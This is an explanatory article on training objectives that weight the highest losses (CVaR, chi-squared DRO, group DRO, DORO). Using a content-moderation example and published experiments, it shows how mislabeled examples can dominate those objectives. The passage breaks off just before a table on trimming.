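# Outliers and Label Noise in Training Objectives That Focus on the Worst Losses

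## Tail objectives and the errors found in training data

A tail objective trains a machine learning model by giving extra weight to the examples, or groups of examples, with the highest losses. An example's loss measures how far the model's prediction is from the recorded label. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, which can be low even when the model fails almost completely on a small group. Developers use tail objectives to prevent this. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas, 2025) lists applications in algorithmic fairness, reinforcement learning and robotics, and in the pretraining, fine-tuning, pruning and alignment of language models. But real training sets contain errors. An example with a wrong label also tends to have a high loss, because a good model predicts the right label, so a tail objective gives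 that example extra weight too.

### Average-loss training and small groups

Average-loss training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes the mean loss over the training set. Every example has equal weight, so a group's weight is proportional to its size.

Suppose a company wants a model that flags harmful comments, and its annotators have labeled 10,000 comments as harmful or harmless, including 100 threats in coded slang. The loss on each comment is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the recorded label, so it is about 0.10 when that probability is 90% and 3.0 when it is 5%. Model A has a loss of 0.10 on each of the 9,900 other comments and 3.0 on each coded threat, for a mean of 0.99 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 3.0 = 0.129. Model B does slightly worse on the other comments, at 0.14, and far better on the coded threats, at 0.51 (a probability of 60%), but its mean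 loss is higher, at 0.144. Average-loss training therefore selects model A, which misses the coded threats. Because these threats are only 1% of the set, cutting the loss on each of them by 1.0 lowers the mean about as much as cutting the loss on every other comment by 0.01.

Real datasets show the same pattern. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained a network to tell blond from dark hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Blond men make up 1,387 of its 162,770 training images. When trained to minimize average loss, the network classified 94.8% of test images correctly overall, but only 41.1% in the group where it did worst. This worst-group accuracy is the usual measure for tail objectives.

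A model's neglect of some users can also worsen with retraining. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) modeled a service that retrains on its own users' data. Users with high losses leave, so the next training set contains fewer people like them, and the next model performs worse for the similar users who stayed. In the paper's simulations, this happened even when two groups started at equal size with similar accuracy.

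### CVaR, chi-squared DRO and group DRO

Most tail objectives are forms of distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which minimizes the loss under the worst reweighting or shift of the data within a set limit. The forms below differ in which reweightings or shifts they allow.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure in wide use in finance, is the mean loss over the worst fraction α of the examples. This α is the tail fraction. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, give the formula as

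CVaR_α = inf over η of { η + (1/α) · E[max(loss − η, 0)] }

where E is the average over the data. The best η is the loss that a share α of the examples exceeds. With α at 1% in the moderation example, η sits at the edge of the 100 highest losses, and the second term adds the average amount by which those 100 exceed it, so the result is simply their mean. Each of the 100 gets a weight of 1/100 in training, against 1/10,000 under average-loss training, and the other 9,900 comments get no weight at all. Model A now scores 3.0 and model B 0.51, which reverses the choice.

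Chi-squared DRO sets its limit on the chi-squared divergence: half the average squared difference between an example's weight and 1, where 1 stands for an equal share. To protect groups of share α, Zhai and colleagues set the limit at ½(1/α − 1)². The objective then becomes

inf over η of { η + √(1 + (1/α − 1)²) · √E[max(loss − η, 0)²] }

Examples with losses below η again get no weight. Above η, an example's weight is proportional to how far its loss exceeds η, so the highest losses get the most weight.

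That difference matters a lot when some labels are wrong. CVaR with α at 1% gives no comment more than 1% of the weight. The chi-squared limit at the same α is about 4,900, and spreading all the weight evenly over 100 comments uses only 49.5 of it. The limit therefore allows 99% of the weight to go to one comment, so one labeling mistake with an extreme loss could dominate the objective. Hashimoto and colleagues point out that developers can also tune η directly, in which case the concentration depends on the value they choose.

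Group DRO requires a group label on every training example, but not at test time. It minimizes the mean loss of the group with the highest mean loss. The usual algorithm gives each group a weight, which is split equally among the group's examples. At each step, the weight grows exponentially with the group's loss. *Contextures* (Zhai, 2025) describes this update alongside importance weighting, where the developer fixes the weights in advance.

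None of these objectives helps if the model can memorize the training set. When Sagawa and colleagues trained with default settings on CelebA, both average-loss training and group DRO reached at least 99.9% accuracy on the worst group in training, so there was almost no loss left to reweight, and both scored 41.1% on the worst group in testing. A much stronger penalty on large model parameters kept the network from fitting every image. Group DRO then reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.7%, against 37.8% for average-loss training with the same penalty, though its average accuracy was 2.3 points lower. When some labels are wrong, the penalty also keeps the model from memorizing those, so the mislabeled examples keep their high losses and the extra weight that comes with them. The benefit is also less dependable than the CelebA results suggest. Zhai cites a large empirical comparison in which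 reweighting did no better than well-tuned average-loss training on most real datasets.

### Why the worst share covers groups that nobody has labeled

Often nobody knows which groups matter, or the training data do not record them. CVaR needs only a lower bound on group size. If a group makes up at least a share α of the data, its mean loss cannot exceed the mean of the same number of highest losses, and narrowing that set to the worst share α cannot lower the mean. The group's mean loss is therefore at most CVaR_α. In the moderation example, no set of 100 comments can have a higher mean loss than the 100 comments with the highest losses. If training brings the mean of those 100 losses down to 0.5, every group of 100 or more comments has a mean loss of 0.5 or less, including groups the company has never thought of.

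Zhai and colleagues prove that when α is the size of the smallest group, worst-group loss ≤ CVaR ≤ chi-squared DRO. Zhai's later thesis states the bound for the wider family that includes chi-squared DRO only for α up to about 36.8%. These inequalities concern the loss on the distribution behind the training data. A model can still do worse on new examples from a small group, as the memorizing networks did on CelebA.

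Hashimoto and colleagues tested chi-squared DRO without group labels. In a simulated classification task, accuracy on the minority stayed at 75% even when the minority shrank to 1% of the data. They also trained simple autocomplete systems on tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, and paid crowd workers to retype tweets with them. They then used the workers' answers to simulate user numbers over time. In this simulation, chi-squared DRO raised the minority group's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 on a five-point scale and its retention from 0.7 to 0.85, while the other group did slightly worse.

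A low CVaR implies that every large enough group does well, but a high CVaR does not imply that any real group does badly, because the 100 comments with the highest losses need not have anything in common. According to Hashimoto and colleagues, their bound is tight when everyone in a group has about the same loss, and loosest when a group with a low average loss contains a small tail of very high ones. In the second case, the objective focuses training on a group that was already doing well.

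### Four kinds of high-loss example

A comment can end up in the tail for different reasons. A mislabeled comment has intact text but the wrong label, as when an annotator clicks "harmful" under "see you at practice tomorrow". A corrupted input may have the right label for the comment the annotator read, but the stored text is different because an export cut it short or scrambled its characters. Both are outliers, meaning training examples that do not come from the distribution the model should learn.

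Ambiguous comments are harder to categorize. Competent annotators disagree about a sarcastic insult between friends, and the dataset records whichever label happened to win. If annotators split evenly, the best possible prediction is 50%, which gives a loss of 0.69 whatever the recorded label. Further training cannot reduce the average loss on such comments below that, so they can stay in the tail of the loss distribution even when the model is otherwise excellent.

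Finally, rare examples are correctly labeled but come from a small group that the model handles badly. The coded threats are rare examples, and they are the reason for using a tail objective.

The loss does not separate these cases. Suppose a coded threat and the message about practice are both labeled "harmful", and the model gives each a 5% probability of being harmful. Both then have a loss of 3.0. The model needs more weight on the threat because it is wrong about it, but it is already right about the message, so more weight on that label will teach it to flag harmless comments.

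### Two models of bad data

Any claim that a method tolerates bad data depends on a model of how the data went bad. The older of the two standard models is random contamination, which goes back to the statistician Peter Huber. It treats the training distribution as a mixture:

P_train = (1 − noise rate) × P_clean + noise rate × P_bad

The noise rate is the true share of training examples that are mislabeled or corrupted, and P_bad can be any distribution. The noise rate must be below one half, because otherwise the bad data could be mistaken for the main body of the data. At a noise rate of 1%, about 100 of the 10,000 comments come from P_bad, and the clean comments still include about 99 coded threats.

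The stronger model, in the definition that Li and colleagues use, lets an adversary inspect a clean sample and replace a fixed share of it with arbitrary points. If that share is again 1%, the adversary can replace all 100 coded threats with misleading comments, and no training method could then learn the coded threats from that sample.

Annotators are not adversaries, but their mistakes do not always fit random contamination. If a dataset of 10,000 examples contains 100 coded threats, and annotators fail to recognize half of them and label them harmless, 0.5% of all labels are wrong. Random contamination at that rate would leave 99.5% of every group intact on average, so it would need a noise rate of 50% to fit these errors. The adversarial model covers them at 0.5%. A guarantee for random contamination at a low noise rate therefore provides little assurance when errors cluster in a small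 group, which is the kind of group a tail objective is supposed to protect.

### Two meanings of "robust"

The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) traces the term "distributional robustness" to Huber, who used it in 1981 for methods that produce sound decisions when the data contain outliers. But in DRO the term now usually means robustness to a shift between the training data and the data the model is used on.

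Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, explain the contrast by the order of events. A shift at test time happens after the developer has chosen the model. The developer cannot react to it and has to prepare for the worst distribution near the data, which gives a min-max problem:

min over models, max over nearby distributions, of the expected loss

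Contamination happens before the choice. The developer can still try to undo it, and so looks for a model together with a plausible clean version of the data that the model fits well:

min over models, min over possible clean distributions, of the expected loss

Changing "max" to "min" turns the pessimistic problem, which moves weight onto high-loss examples, into the optimistic one, which moves weight off them. Li and colleagues call CVaR "the opposite of robust estimation with data contamination" because its worst-case distribution discards the examples with the lowest losses, whereas an estimator built to resist outliers would discard extreme ones. In the moderation example, CVaR with α at 1% trains on exactly the 100 comments that a simple outlier filter would delete if it were set to remove 1% of the data. The filter does harm if those comments are coded threats, and CVaR does harm if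 they are annotation mistakes. In a real dataset, the 100 will usually be a mixture of both.

Hashimoto and colleagues raised this conflict in 2018, at the end of the paper that proposed chi-squared DRO for unknown groups. They warned that high-loss examples planted by an adversary can easily resemble a minority group, and that noisy data substantially loosen the bound on group losses. They left open whether one algorithm could be both fair to unknown groups and robust to outliers. Zhai and colleagues gave the first direct answer with their method, DORO.

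## Measuring how much of the tail is label noise

A tail objective can mostly help rare examples or mostly amplify labeling mistakes, depending on what its tail contains. In a second version of the moderation example, 9,750 of the 10,000 comments are ordinary ones that the model handles well, with a loss of 0.1 each. Another 50 are rare harmful comments, such as coded threats. The model gives each of these only a 13.5% probability of being harmful, for a loss of 2.0. The remaining 200 comments are mislabeled, which makes the noise rate 2%. The model gives each wrong label a probability of 5%, for a loss of 3.0.

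Here the mislabeled comments have higher losses than the rare ones, which is the worse of the two orders but a realistic one. A model trained on thousands of harmless comments about sports practice will give the next one a very high probability of being harmless, so a wrong "harmful" label on it produces a very high loss. The same model may misclassify a comment that contains an unfamiliar phrase, but with less confidence, so the loss will be lower.

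### Shares of the weight

Under CVaR, every comment in the tail has the same weight, so the shares follow from counting.

| Objective | Comments with weight | Mislabeled | Rare harmful | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 10,000 | 2% | 0.5% | 97.5% |
| CVaR, α = 5% | 500 | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| CVaR, α = 2.5% | 250 | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| CVaR, α = 1% | 100 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Going from average loss to CVaR at 2.5% multiplies the weight of the rare harmful comments by 40, as intended, but it also does this to the mislabeled comments. At 1%, the 100 comments with the highest losses are all mislabeled, so the rare harmful ones get no weight, which is less than under average-loss training. A developer who set α to the size of the smallest group worth protecting, here 0.5%, would train only on 50 mislabeled comments.

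The mislabeled share of a CVaR tail is at most the noise rate divided by α. With 2% noise, mislabeled examples can fill at most 8% of the tail when α is 25%, but they can fill all of it once α falls to 2%. The actual share depends on how their losses compare with those of the other examples.

### The pull on the model

An example's weight is only part of its influence, because training moves the model along the gradient of the loss. In a two-class model, the raw output, or logit, determines the probability p that the model gives to the recorded label. With the logarithmic loss used here, also called cross-entropy, the gradient on the logit has the size

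1 − p = 1 − exp(−loss)

The gradient of the loss with respect to the logit therefore has magnitude 0.095 for an ordinary comment, 0.865 for a rare harmful comment and 0.950 for a mislabeled one. Multiplying each magnitude by the number of comments in that group gives the group's contribution to the total.

| Comments | Pull of each | Share under average loss | Share under CVaR, α = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
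| Ordinary | 0.095 | 80% | 9% |
| Rare harmful | 0.865 | 4% | 17% |
| Mislabeled | 0.950 | 16% | 74% |

Wrong labels already have eight times their proportional influence under average-loss training. The large number of ordinary comments limits their effect, since many of these comments pull the model in the opposite direction. A message about practice wrongly labeled "harmful" competes with thousands of similar messages that are labeled correctly. CVaR at 5% gives weight to only 250 of the 9,750 ordinary comments, so most of that opposing influence disappears.

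It returns only when the model has become worse on the ordinary comments. If a large set of harmless comments look alike to the model and 2% are labeled harmful by mistake, the model has to give all of them the same probability of being harmful. Average-loss training settles at 2%, which matches the labels. Under CVaR with α at 5%, the mislabeled comments fill 40% of the tail, and the best probability is 40%. In general, the best probability is the noise rate divided by α, up to a maximum of 50%. Above 50%, the correctly labeled comments would have higher losses and fill the tail.

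With α at 4% or less, the model in this calculation ends up predicting exactly 50% for comments of which 98% are labeled "harmless". If a filter flags everything above 50%, a small change in the model's parameters can then move thousands of these comments across the threshold at once. This hardly changes the tail loss, but it does change the accuracy. Real models can tell many comments apart, so the effect will be weaker in practice, but it is a plausible explanation for the unstable accuracy in the experiments below.

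### How fast the weight grows with the loss

CVaR is the mildest of the common tail objectives in one respect: an example's weight stops growing once it is in the tail, whereas under chi-squared DRO it keeps rising with the loss. Exponential weighting, which group DRO applies to whole groups, is steeper still:

weight ∝ exp(loss / τ)

The parameter τ, often called a temperature, sets how sharply the weights favor high losses. Weights of this form result when the developer penalizes reweighting by its Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of the distance between two distributions. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a general score, though the score in its own method is not the loss.

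In the moderation example, chi-squared DRO puts much more weight on the mislabeled comments than CVaR does at the same α. With α at 25%, they get 42% of the weight under chi-squared DRO and 8% under CVaR. At 12.5%, they get all of it under chi-squared DRO and 16% under CVaR. Spreading all the weight evenly over the 200 mislabeled comments produces a chi-squared divergence of 24.5, and the limit, ½(1/α − 1)², reaches 24.5 at α = 12.5%. At that α or any smaller one, the worst allowed reweighting gives the rare harmful comments no weight.

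Exponential weighting gives the mislabeled comments 26% of the weight at τ = 1 and 85% at τ = 0.5. The rare harmful comments get at most about 3.3% at any τ, because lowering τ favors the mislabeled comments more than it favors the harmful ones.

The objectives differ even more when a loss is extreme. Suppose one of the 200 mislabeled comments has a loss of 10 instead of 3 because the model gives its recorded label a very low probability. That comment gets 0.01% of the weight under average-loss training, 0.04% under CVaR with α at 25%, about 0.7% under chi-squared DRO at the same α, and 59% under exponential weighting with τ at 1. A developer who needs a tail objective and suspects a few badly wrong labels therefore has a good reason to prefer CVaR.

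### Hu and colleagues on classification

These differences in growth are central to an early theoretical criticism of DRO. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) study objectives that limit reweighting by a divergence, as chi-squared DRO does. They define one loss function as steeper than another if its slope equals the other's slope multiplied by a factor that never falls as the loss rises. They prove that for a model with a single numerical output, any point DRO training can converge to is also a stationary point of average-loss training with some steeper loss.

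Exponential weighting, for example, multiplies the slope of the two-class cross-entropy loss, 1 − exp(−loss), by exp(loss), which gives exp(loss) − 1. This is the slope of the exponential loss, which Hu and colleagues use as their example of a steeper loss. The weighting raises the pull of a mislabeled comment from 0.95 to 19 at a loss of 3, and from just under 1 to about 22,000 at a loss of 10. Ordinary cross-entropy keeps the pull of any single example below 1, however wrong its label is, and exponential weighting removes that limit.

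Hu and colleagues argue that DRO often fails to produce a more robust classifier, which might have justified its sensitivity to outliers. Classifiers are usually judged at test time by whether the predicted class is right, so each error counts as 1 and each correct answer as 0. With losses of this kind, the worst-case loss rises and falls with the ordinary error rate. For example, CVaR equals the error rate divided by α, up to a maximum of 1, so below that maximum the model with fewer errors also has the lower CVaR. The paper proves a similar result for cross-entropy and related losses: DRO predicts the same classes as the best ordinary classifier if the model can represent any function and has access to the true training distribution. The similar comments described above fit this pattern, since CVaR at 5% raised their predicted probability of being harmful from 2% to 40% without changing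 the predicted class.

They conclude that in classification the steeper loss does more harm than good. For regression, where developers usually train and test with the same loss, they accept that DRO can give real robustness to shifts, but warn that it can be extremely sensitive to outliers and that users need to make sure the dataset contains none. Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho (2025), in *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory*, address this sensitivity by filtering out poorly fitting observations while their DRO method trains.

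The criticism of classification does not apply to every real model, because real models cannot represent every function, and a steeper loss can therefore change which errors they make. On CelebA, Zhai and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 66.4% with CVaR and 67.8% with chi-squared DRO, compared with 53.9% with average-loss training. Average accuracy fell from 95.0% to about 83%. The criticism fits their other two datasets better. On COMPAS, which records whether criminal defendants reoffended, both tail objectives did slightly worse than average-loss training even on the worst group. On CivilComments, which contains online comments labeled for toxicity, the differences were within the margin of error.

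The argument also mostly doesn't apply to group DRO, which can only move weight between groups that the developer has defined. Hu and colleagues themselves recommend restricting the permitted shifts in a structured way.

### Removing and flipping labels on COMPAS

To find out whether outliers cause the poor results, Zhai and colleagues changed the COMPAS training set and kept the methods the same. They trained a small neural network on 5,049 people with average-loss training, CVaR and chi-squared DRO, and tracked its accuracy on four overlapping groups defined by race and sex. On the original data, both DRO methods scored below average-loss training, and their accuracy fluctuated sharply between epochs (passes through the training data). Their DRO losses, however, fell steadily on both the training and the test data. The optimizer was therefore successfully minimizing the DRO objectives,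 and the problem lay in the objectives themselves.

The researchers then removed likely outliers. They trained a model on average loss, deleted the 200 examples with the highest losses, and trained a new model on the rest. After five rounds of this, they had removed 1,000 examples and kept 4,049. On this reduced set, both DRO methods became stable and performed well. The researchers then flipped a random 20% of the remaining labels, about 810 of them. The performance of average-loss training barely changed, while the DRO methods became markedly worse and unstable again.

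The removal stage is weaker evidence about labeling mistakes than the other stage, because deleting high-loss examples also deletes rare and ambiguous ones. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may miss outliers and remove sound data. This limitation is serious on COMPAS, where every method predicted reoffending correctly for only about 68–70% of the test set. If the error rate on the training set was similar, the model misclassified about 1,500 people there, and the 1,000 deleted examples would have come mostly from them. Many of those records were probably accurate, since nobody can predict reoffending reliably from a few recorded facts. The removal stage therefore shows that DRO becomes stable without the highest-loss examples, but not that those examples were mislabeled.

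The flipping stage is more convincing, because the researchers knew which labels were wrong and trained every method on the same wrong labels. But a noise rate of 20% is high, the flips were random, and the deletions had already made the dataset unusually easy. Zhai and colleagues present the results as curves, so the experiment shows the direction of the effect more clearly than its size. In response to these results, they built DORO, which sets aside the highest losses before applying a tail objective.

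### Group DRO and AFR on flipped labels

Jo and colleagues provide more detailed measurements. They randomly flipped 10%, 20% or 30% of the training labels in two image datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA, and a text dataset, CivilComments, then measured worst-group accuracy on clean test labels. Waterbirds consists of pictures of landbirds and waterbirds on land or water backgrounds. In training, the background usually matches the bird, so a model can learn to classify images by the background instead of the bird.

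The experiments included both group DRO and AFR (automatic feature reweighting). AFR trains an ordinary model, then retrains only its last layer, with more weight on the examples the first model predicts poorly. It does not need group labels for the training set.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | No added noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, group DRO | 90.6 | 72.9 | 54.3 | 52.2 |
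| Waterbirds, AFR | 88.3 | 58.7 | 61.2 | 52.9 |
| CelebA, group DRO | 89.3 | 66.9 | 59.5 | 54.8 |
| CelebA, AFR | 80.9 | 69.4 | 67.7 | 58.8 |
| CivilComments, group DRO | 69.0 | 57.6 | 57.2 | 50.1 |
| CivilComments, AFR | 66.2 | 64.6 | 65.4 | 63.3 |

On both image datasets, the methods lose much of their accuracy at the first step, when only 10% of the labels are wrong. Group DRO loses accuracy too, even though its group labels prevent it from picking out individual examples by their loss.

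The sizes of the groups help explain this. The Waterbirds training set has 3,498 landbirds on land but only 56 waterbirds on land. Flipping 10% of the labels marks about 350 of those landbirds as waterbirds, while about 50 of the real waterbirds on land keep the right label. If the developer forms groups from the recorded label and the background, about 87% of the group recorded as waterbirds on land is mislabeled, rising to 96% at 30% noise. CelebA has the same problem, with 66,874 men who are not blond and 1,387 who are. At 10% noise, about 84% of the men labeled blond would have other hair colors. Group DRO gives a group like this a large weight because its loss is high, and then trains the model mostly on mislabeled examples.

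If a developer knew the true groups, only 10% of the labels in each would be wrong. But groups are usually defined partly by the label, so when they are built from imperfect labels, the smaller classes are likely to fill up with mislabeled examples from the larger ones. The overall noise rate can look harmless even when this has happened.

AFR looks like an exception on CivilComments, where its accuracy falls by only three points at 30% noise. Jo and colleagues attribute this to how AFR's settings are chosen. When many training labels are wrong, a strong preference for high-loss examples does badly on the validation set, so the chosen settings weight examples almost equally, regardless of loss. AFR still balances the toxic and non-toxic classes, which helps on CivilComments because toxic comments are scarce in every group. Choosing the settings this way worked because the validation labels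 were clean.

Label noise can sharply reduce accuracy when the weights cannot adjust, as in JTT ("just train twice"). JTT trains one model, adds several copies of each example that model gets wrong to a new training set, and trains a second model on the result. In figures that Jo and colleagues take from an earlier study, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds falls from 84.6% without added noise to 2.7% with 30% noise. An accuracy so far below 50% suggests that the second model learned the wrong labels. This is plausible because, if the first model gets exactly the flipped 30% wrong, using each of those examples three times is enough to make wrong labels the majority.

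The benchmark isolates the effect of the objective less well than the COMPAS experiment does, because its noise tables include no average-loss model trained on the same flipped labels. Such a model would have lost accuracy too. The closest comparison is average-loss training without added noise, which reaches a worst-group accuracy of 62.6% on Waterbirds, 47.7% on CelebA and 58.6% on CivilComments. Group DRO falls below these baselines at 20% noise on Waterbirds and at 10% on CivilComments, but stays above the CelebA baseline even at 30%. Group DRO may therefore still help a developer with noisy labels on some datasets, though far less than it would with clean labels.

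Random flips at these rates are also harsher than the errors in many real datasets. Jo and colleagues report smaller losses for their method, POTER, and generally for an earlier method, kNN-RAD, which corrects labels before retraining.

### The claim that mislabeled examples do not dominate

Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*. Their method, CreDRO, trains several networks with different tail fractions and uses their disagreement to estimate how uncertain a prediction is. They argue that mislabeled examples have erratic losses during training, while examples from minority groups have consistently high losses because the training data contain too few of them. If so, mislabeled examples are unlikely to dominate the selected tail from one epoch to the next.

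A test of CreDRO's robustness to noise flipped 10% or 20% of the training labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. It compared CreDRO with a variant that selects examples at random instead of by loss. The main measure was the probability that an image from another dataset gets a higher uncertainty estimate than a CIFAR-10 test image. With 20% of the labels flipped, CreDRO scored 88.9% on photographs of house numbers, against 83.8% for random selection. On images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, it scored 82.9% against 78.4%.

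The accuracy of the individual networks is more relevant to tail objectives, and it also supports Wang and colleagues to some extent. At 20% noise, the network with a tail fraction of 50%, which trained on the harder half of each batch (the small set of examples used in one update), classified 85.4% of the clean test images correctly. The network in the same ensemble that trained on every example, that is, with average-loss training, reached 83.8%. At 10% noise, the two were almost equal. Training on the harder half clearly did not do serious damage to accuracy in these networks.

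But the tail fractions in this experiment run from 50% to 100%, which is too large for mislabeled examples to make up most of the tail. At 20% noise, about 26 of the 128 images in a batch are mislabeled, and the most selective network trains on 64. Even if those 64 included every mislabeled image, correct labels would still outnumber wrong ones by about three to two. At 10% noise, at most a fifth of the selected images could be mislabeled. For mislabeled images to be a majority, α would have to be below 40% at 20% noise and below 20% at 10% noise, and Wang and colleagues deliberately avoid such small values because they can destabilize training.

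Having ten classes gives further protection, because random flips spread the wrong labels over the nine other classes. If 40% of the selected cat images have wrong labels, each wrong class gets only about 4% of the labels, while "cat" still has 60%. In a two-class task such as content moderation, all 40% would go to the other class.

The experiment also does not test the explanation. Wang and colleagues do not report how many of the selected examples were mislabeled, or whether the same ones were selected again in later epochs. CIFAR-10 has ten equally large classes and no marked minority groups, so the results cannot show that the selection favored minority examples over mistakes. They support only the narrower claim that choosing examples by loss works better than choosing them at random when up to 20% of the labels have random errors and the tail fraction is at least 50%. This does not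 conflict with the collapse of group DRO on Waterbirds, where wrong labels probably made up most of the group that the objective favored.

### Checks for a training run

Developers rarely know the noise rate in advance, but three checks can show whether label errors dominate a tail objective. The first two need a validation set with reliable labels and known groups.

**Accuracy over time.** A warning sign is worst-group accuracy that swings from epoch to epoch while the training loss falls smoothly, as on COMPAS. Some movement is normal, so the developer should compare the swings with those of an average-loss run on the same data. On CelebA, Zhai and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of test accuracy across epochs. For worst-group accuracy, it was 8.6 percentage points with average-loss training, 19.1 with chi-squared DRO and 21.5 with CVaR. For average accuracy, the figures were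 0.7, 8.9 and 11.5 points, a much larger relative difference. Average accuracy is therefore worth plotting too, especially when the worst group has few validation examples, which alone makes its accuracy noisy.

**Accuracy at different tail fractions.** The developer trains the model several times, for example with α at 50%, 25%, 10%, 5% and 2.5%. On clean data, worst-group accuracy should generally stay level or improve as α shrinks toward the size of the smallest important group. If accuracy starts to fall well before α reaches that size, wrong labels may be filling the tail. They can make up most of the tail once α is less than twice the noise rate, which is 4% in the moderation example. In Zhai and colleagues' tests on CelebA, the best α for every tail objective they tried was much larger than the smallest group's share of about 0.8%.

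Small tails can cause both symptoms without any wrong labels, because each update then depends on very few examples. With a batch of 128 and α at 1%, the model learns from a single example per update. The random selection that Wang and colleagues used is a useful control. If a run that picks the same number of examples at random is just as unstable, the developer should try larger batches or a lower learning rate before suspecting the labels. If only the loss-based run is unstable, the examples in the tail are the more likely cause.

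**A hand audit of 100 examples.** This check is the most direct, and it needs no group labels. The developer computes the loss of every training example, draws 100 at random from the tail and has people label them again. Several details affect how far the result can be trusted:

- The losses should come from a model that has not memorized the training set, since a memorized mistake has a low loss and drops out of the tail. One way to ensure this is to split the data into five parts and compute the losses on each part with a model trained on the other four.
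- The reviewers should not see the recorded label or the model's prediction. Mixing in some examples from outside the tail keeps them from assuming that every label is suspicious, and it shows how often they disagree with ordinary labels.
- Reviewers need a category for cases on which competent people disagree. Otherwise, ambiguous examples will inflate the count of mistakes.
- Under chi-squared DRO or exponential weighting, the developer should draw examples with a probability proportional to their weight, allowing repeats. The mislabeled share of the draw then estimates the mislabeled share of the weight.

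In the moderation example with α at 5%, an audit of 100 comments from the tail would find about 40 mislabeled comments, 10 rare harmful ones and 50 ordinary ones. With a sample this small, the true share of mislabeled comments in the tail would be roughly 30% to 50%, which is precise enough to distinguish a tail with a few labeling mistakes from one made up largely of them. Multiplying the 40% by α gives a minimum noise rate of 2% for the whole dataset, because any mislabeled comments outside the tail would add to it.

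The count of rare examples is just as important but less certain. Finding 10 in a sample of 100 is compatible with a true share of about 5% to 17%. If the reviewers find none, the share is probably below 3%, or fewer than 15 comments in a tail of 500. The tail objective then puts almost none of its extra weight on the rare comments that were the reason for using it.

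## Trimming the largest losses before averaging the tail

If an audit finds that mislabeled examples fill the top of the loss distribution, one remedy is to skip the highest losses and train on the ones just below them. DORO (distributional and outlier robust optimization; Zhai et al., 2021) does this inside an ordinary training loop. The user chooses the tail fraction α and the fraction ε of examples to set aside as suspected outliers, starting with the highest losses.

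### One training step of DORO

Each step works on one batch:

1. Draw n training examples and compute the loss of each under the current model.
2. Sort the losses from highest to lowest.
3. Set aside the εn examples with the highest losses, rounding εn down to a whole number.
4. Find the η that minimizes the tail objective on the remaining examples.
5. Hold η fixed and take one gradient step on the model's parameters.

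The tail objective in step 4 can be CVaR or chi-squared DRO. For CVaR, the best η is the loss at the edge of the tail among the remaining examples. Chi-squared DRO has no such shortcut in general, so Zhai and colleagues search for η with Brent's method, a standard routine for minimizing a function of one variable.

The CelebA experiments used batches of 400 images, and the best CVaR version of DORO had ε at 0.5% and α at 20%. Each step therefore set aside the 2 images with the highest losses and trained on the about 80 with the highest losses among the other 398. With the same ε and a batch of 128, the number of images to set aside is 0.64, which rounds down to zero, so DORO becomes an ordinary tail objective.

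DORO repeats step 3 from scratch on every batch, so it never discards an example permanently. A discarded example returns to training if its loss later falls enough. The repeated deletions on COMPAS were permanent and required the whole dataset in advance, whereas DORO can train on a stream of new examples.

In mathematical terms, DORO combines the two meanings of "robust":

min over models, min over possible clean distributions, max over reweightings, of the expected loss

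The candidates for the clean distribution are all the distributions that could remain after removing a share ε of the data. The inner minimum selects the candidate with the lowest losses, so "clean" here only means having low loss under the current model. Zhai and colleagues note that the true clean distribution is among the candidates whenever ε is at least the noise rate. But the minimum may select a different candidate, and a larger ε allows more correctly labeled examples to be removed along with the mislabeled ones.

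### CVaR-DORO as an average between two quantiles

With CVaR as the tail objective, DORO has a simple description. Setting aside the top ε leaves a share 1 − ε of the data. The worst α of what is left makes up a share α(1 − ε) of the original data and lies directly below the trimmed part. CVaR-DORO is therefore the mean of the losses between the quantiles

(1 − ε)(1 − α) and 1 − ε

where the quantile u is the loss that a share u of the examples does not exceed. With α at 5% and ε at 2%, the average runs from the 93.1% quantile to the 98% quantile. In a set of 10,000 comments, those are the losses ranked 201st to 690th from the top.

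This makes CVaR-DORO a case of interval CVaR, the mean loss between any two quantiles a and b:

interval CVaR = 1/(b − a) · ∫ from a to b of q(u) du

where q(u) is the loss at quantile u. You and Liu (2026), in *Quantification of Tail-trimming Effects for Interval CVaR Based Nonlinear Regression*, credit the definition to Liu and Pang in 2022. Setting b to 1 gives ordinary CVaR, and setting a to 0 as well gives the average loss. With a at 0, b below 1 and a squared loss, it becomes least trimmed squares, which Rousseeuw introduced for linear regression in 1984. Least trimmed squares ignores the largest losses and weights all the others equally. CVaR-DORO also ignores the smallest ones.

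The sum of ranked range, which Shu Hu and colleagues proposed in 2020, does the same trimming by subtraction. It is the sum of the k largest losses minus the sum of the m largest, where m is smaller than k. In the second version of the moderation example, the 690 largest losses add up to 744 and the 200 largest to 600. Dividing the difference of 144 by the 490 comments in between gives 0.29, which equals the CVaR-DORO loss for α at 5% and ε at 2%.

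The subtraction is useful for optimization. If every example's loss is a convex function of the model's parameters, both sums are convex too, and algorithms exist for minimizing a difference of convex functions. These algorithms replace the subtracted sum with a linear approximation around the current parameters, solve the resulting convex problem, and repeat. You and Liu list several such algorithms for trimmed objectives, including one by Liu and Pang that uses random samples of the data and does not need a differentiable loss.

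### Trimming in the moderation example

In the second version of the example, 200 mislabeled comments each have a loss of 3.0, 50 rare harmful comments have a loss of 2.0, and 9,750 ordinary comments have a loss of 0.1. The table below shows how the tail changes with ε when α is 5%. The last column gives the rare comments' share of the total pull on the model, calculated from the gradients as before.

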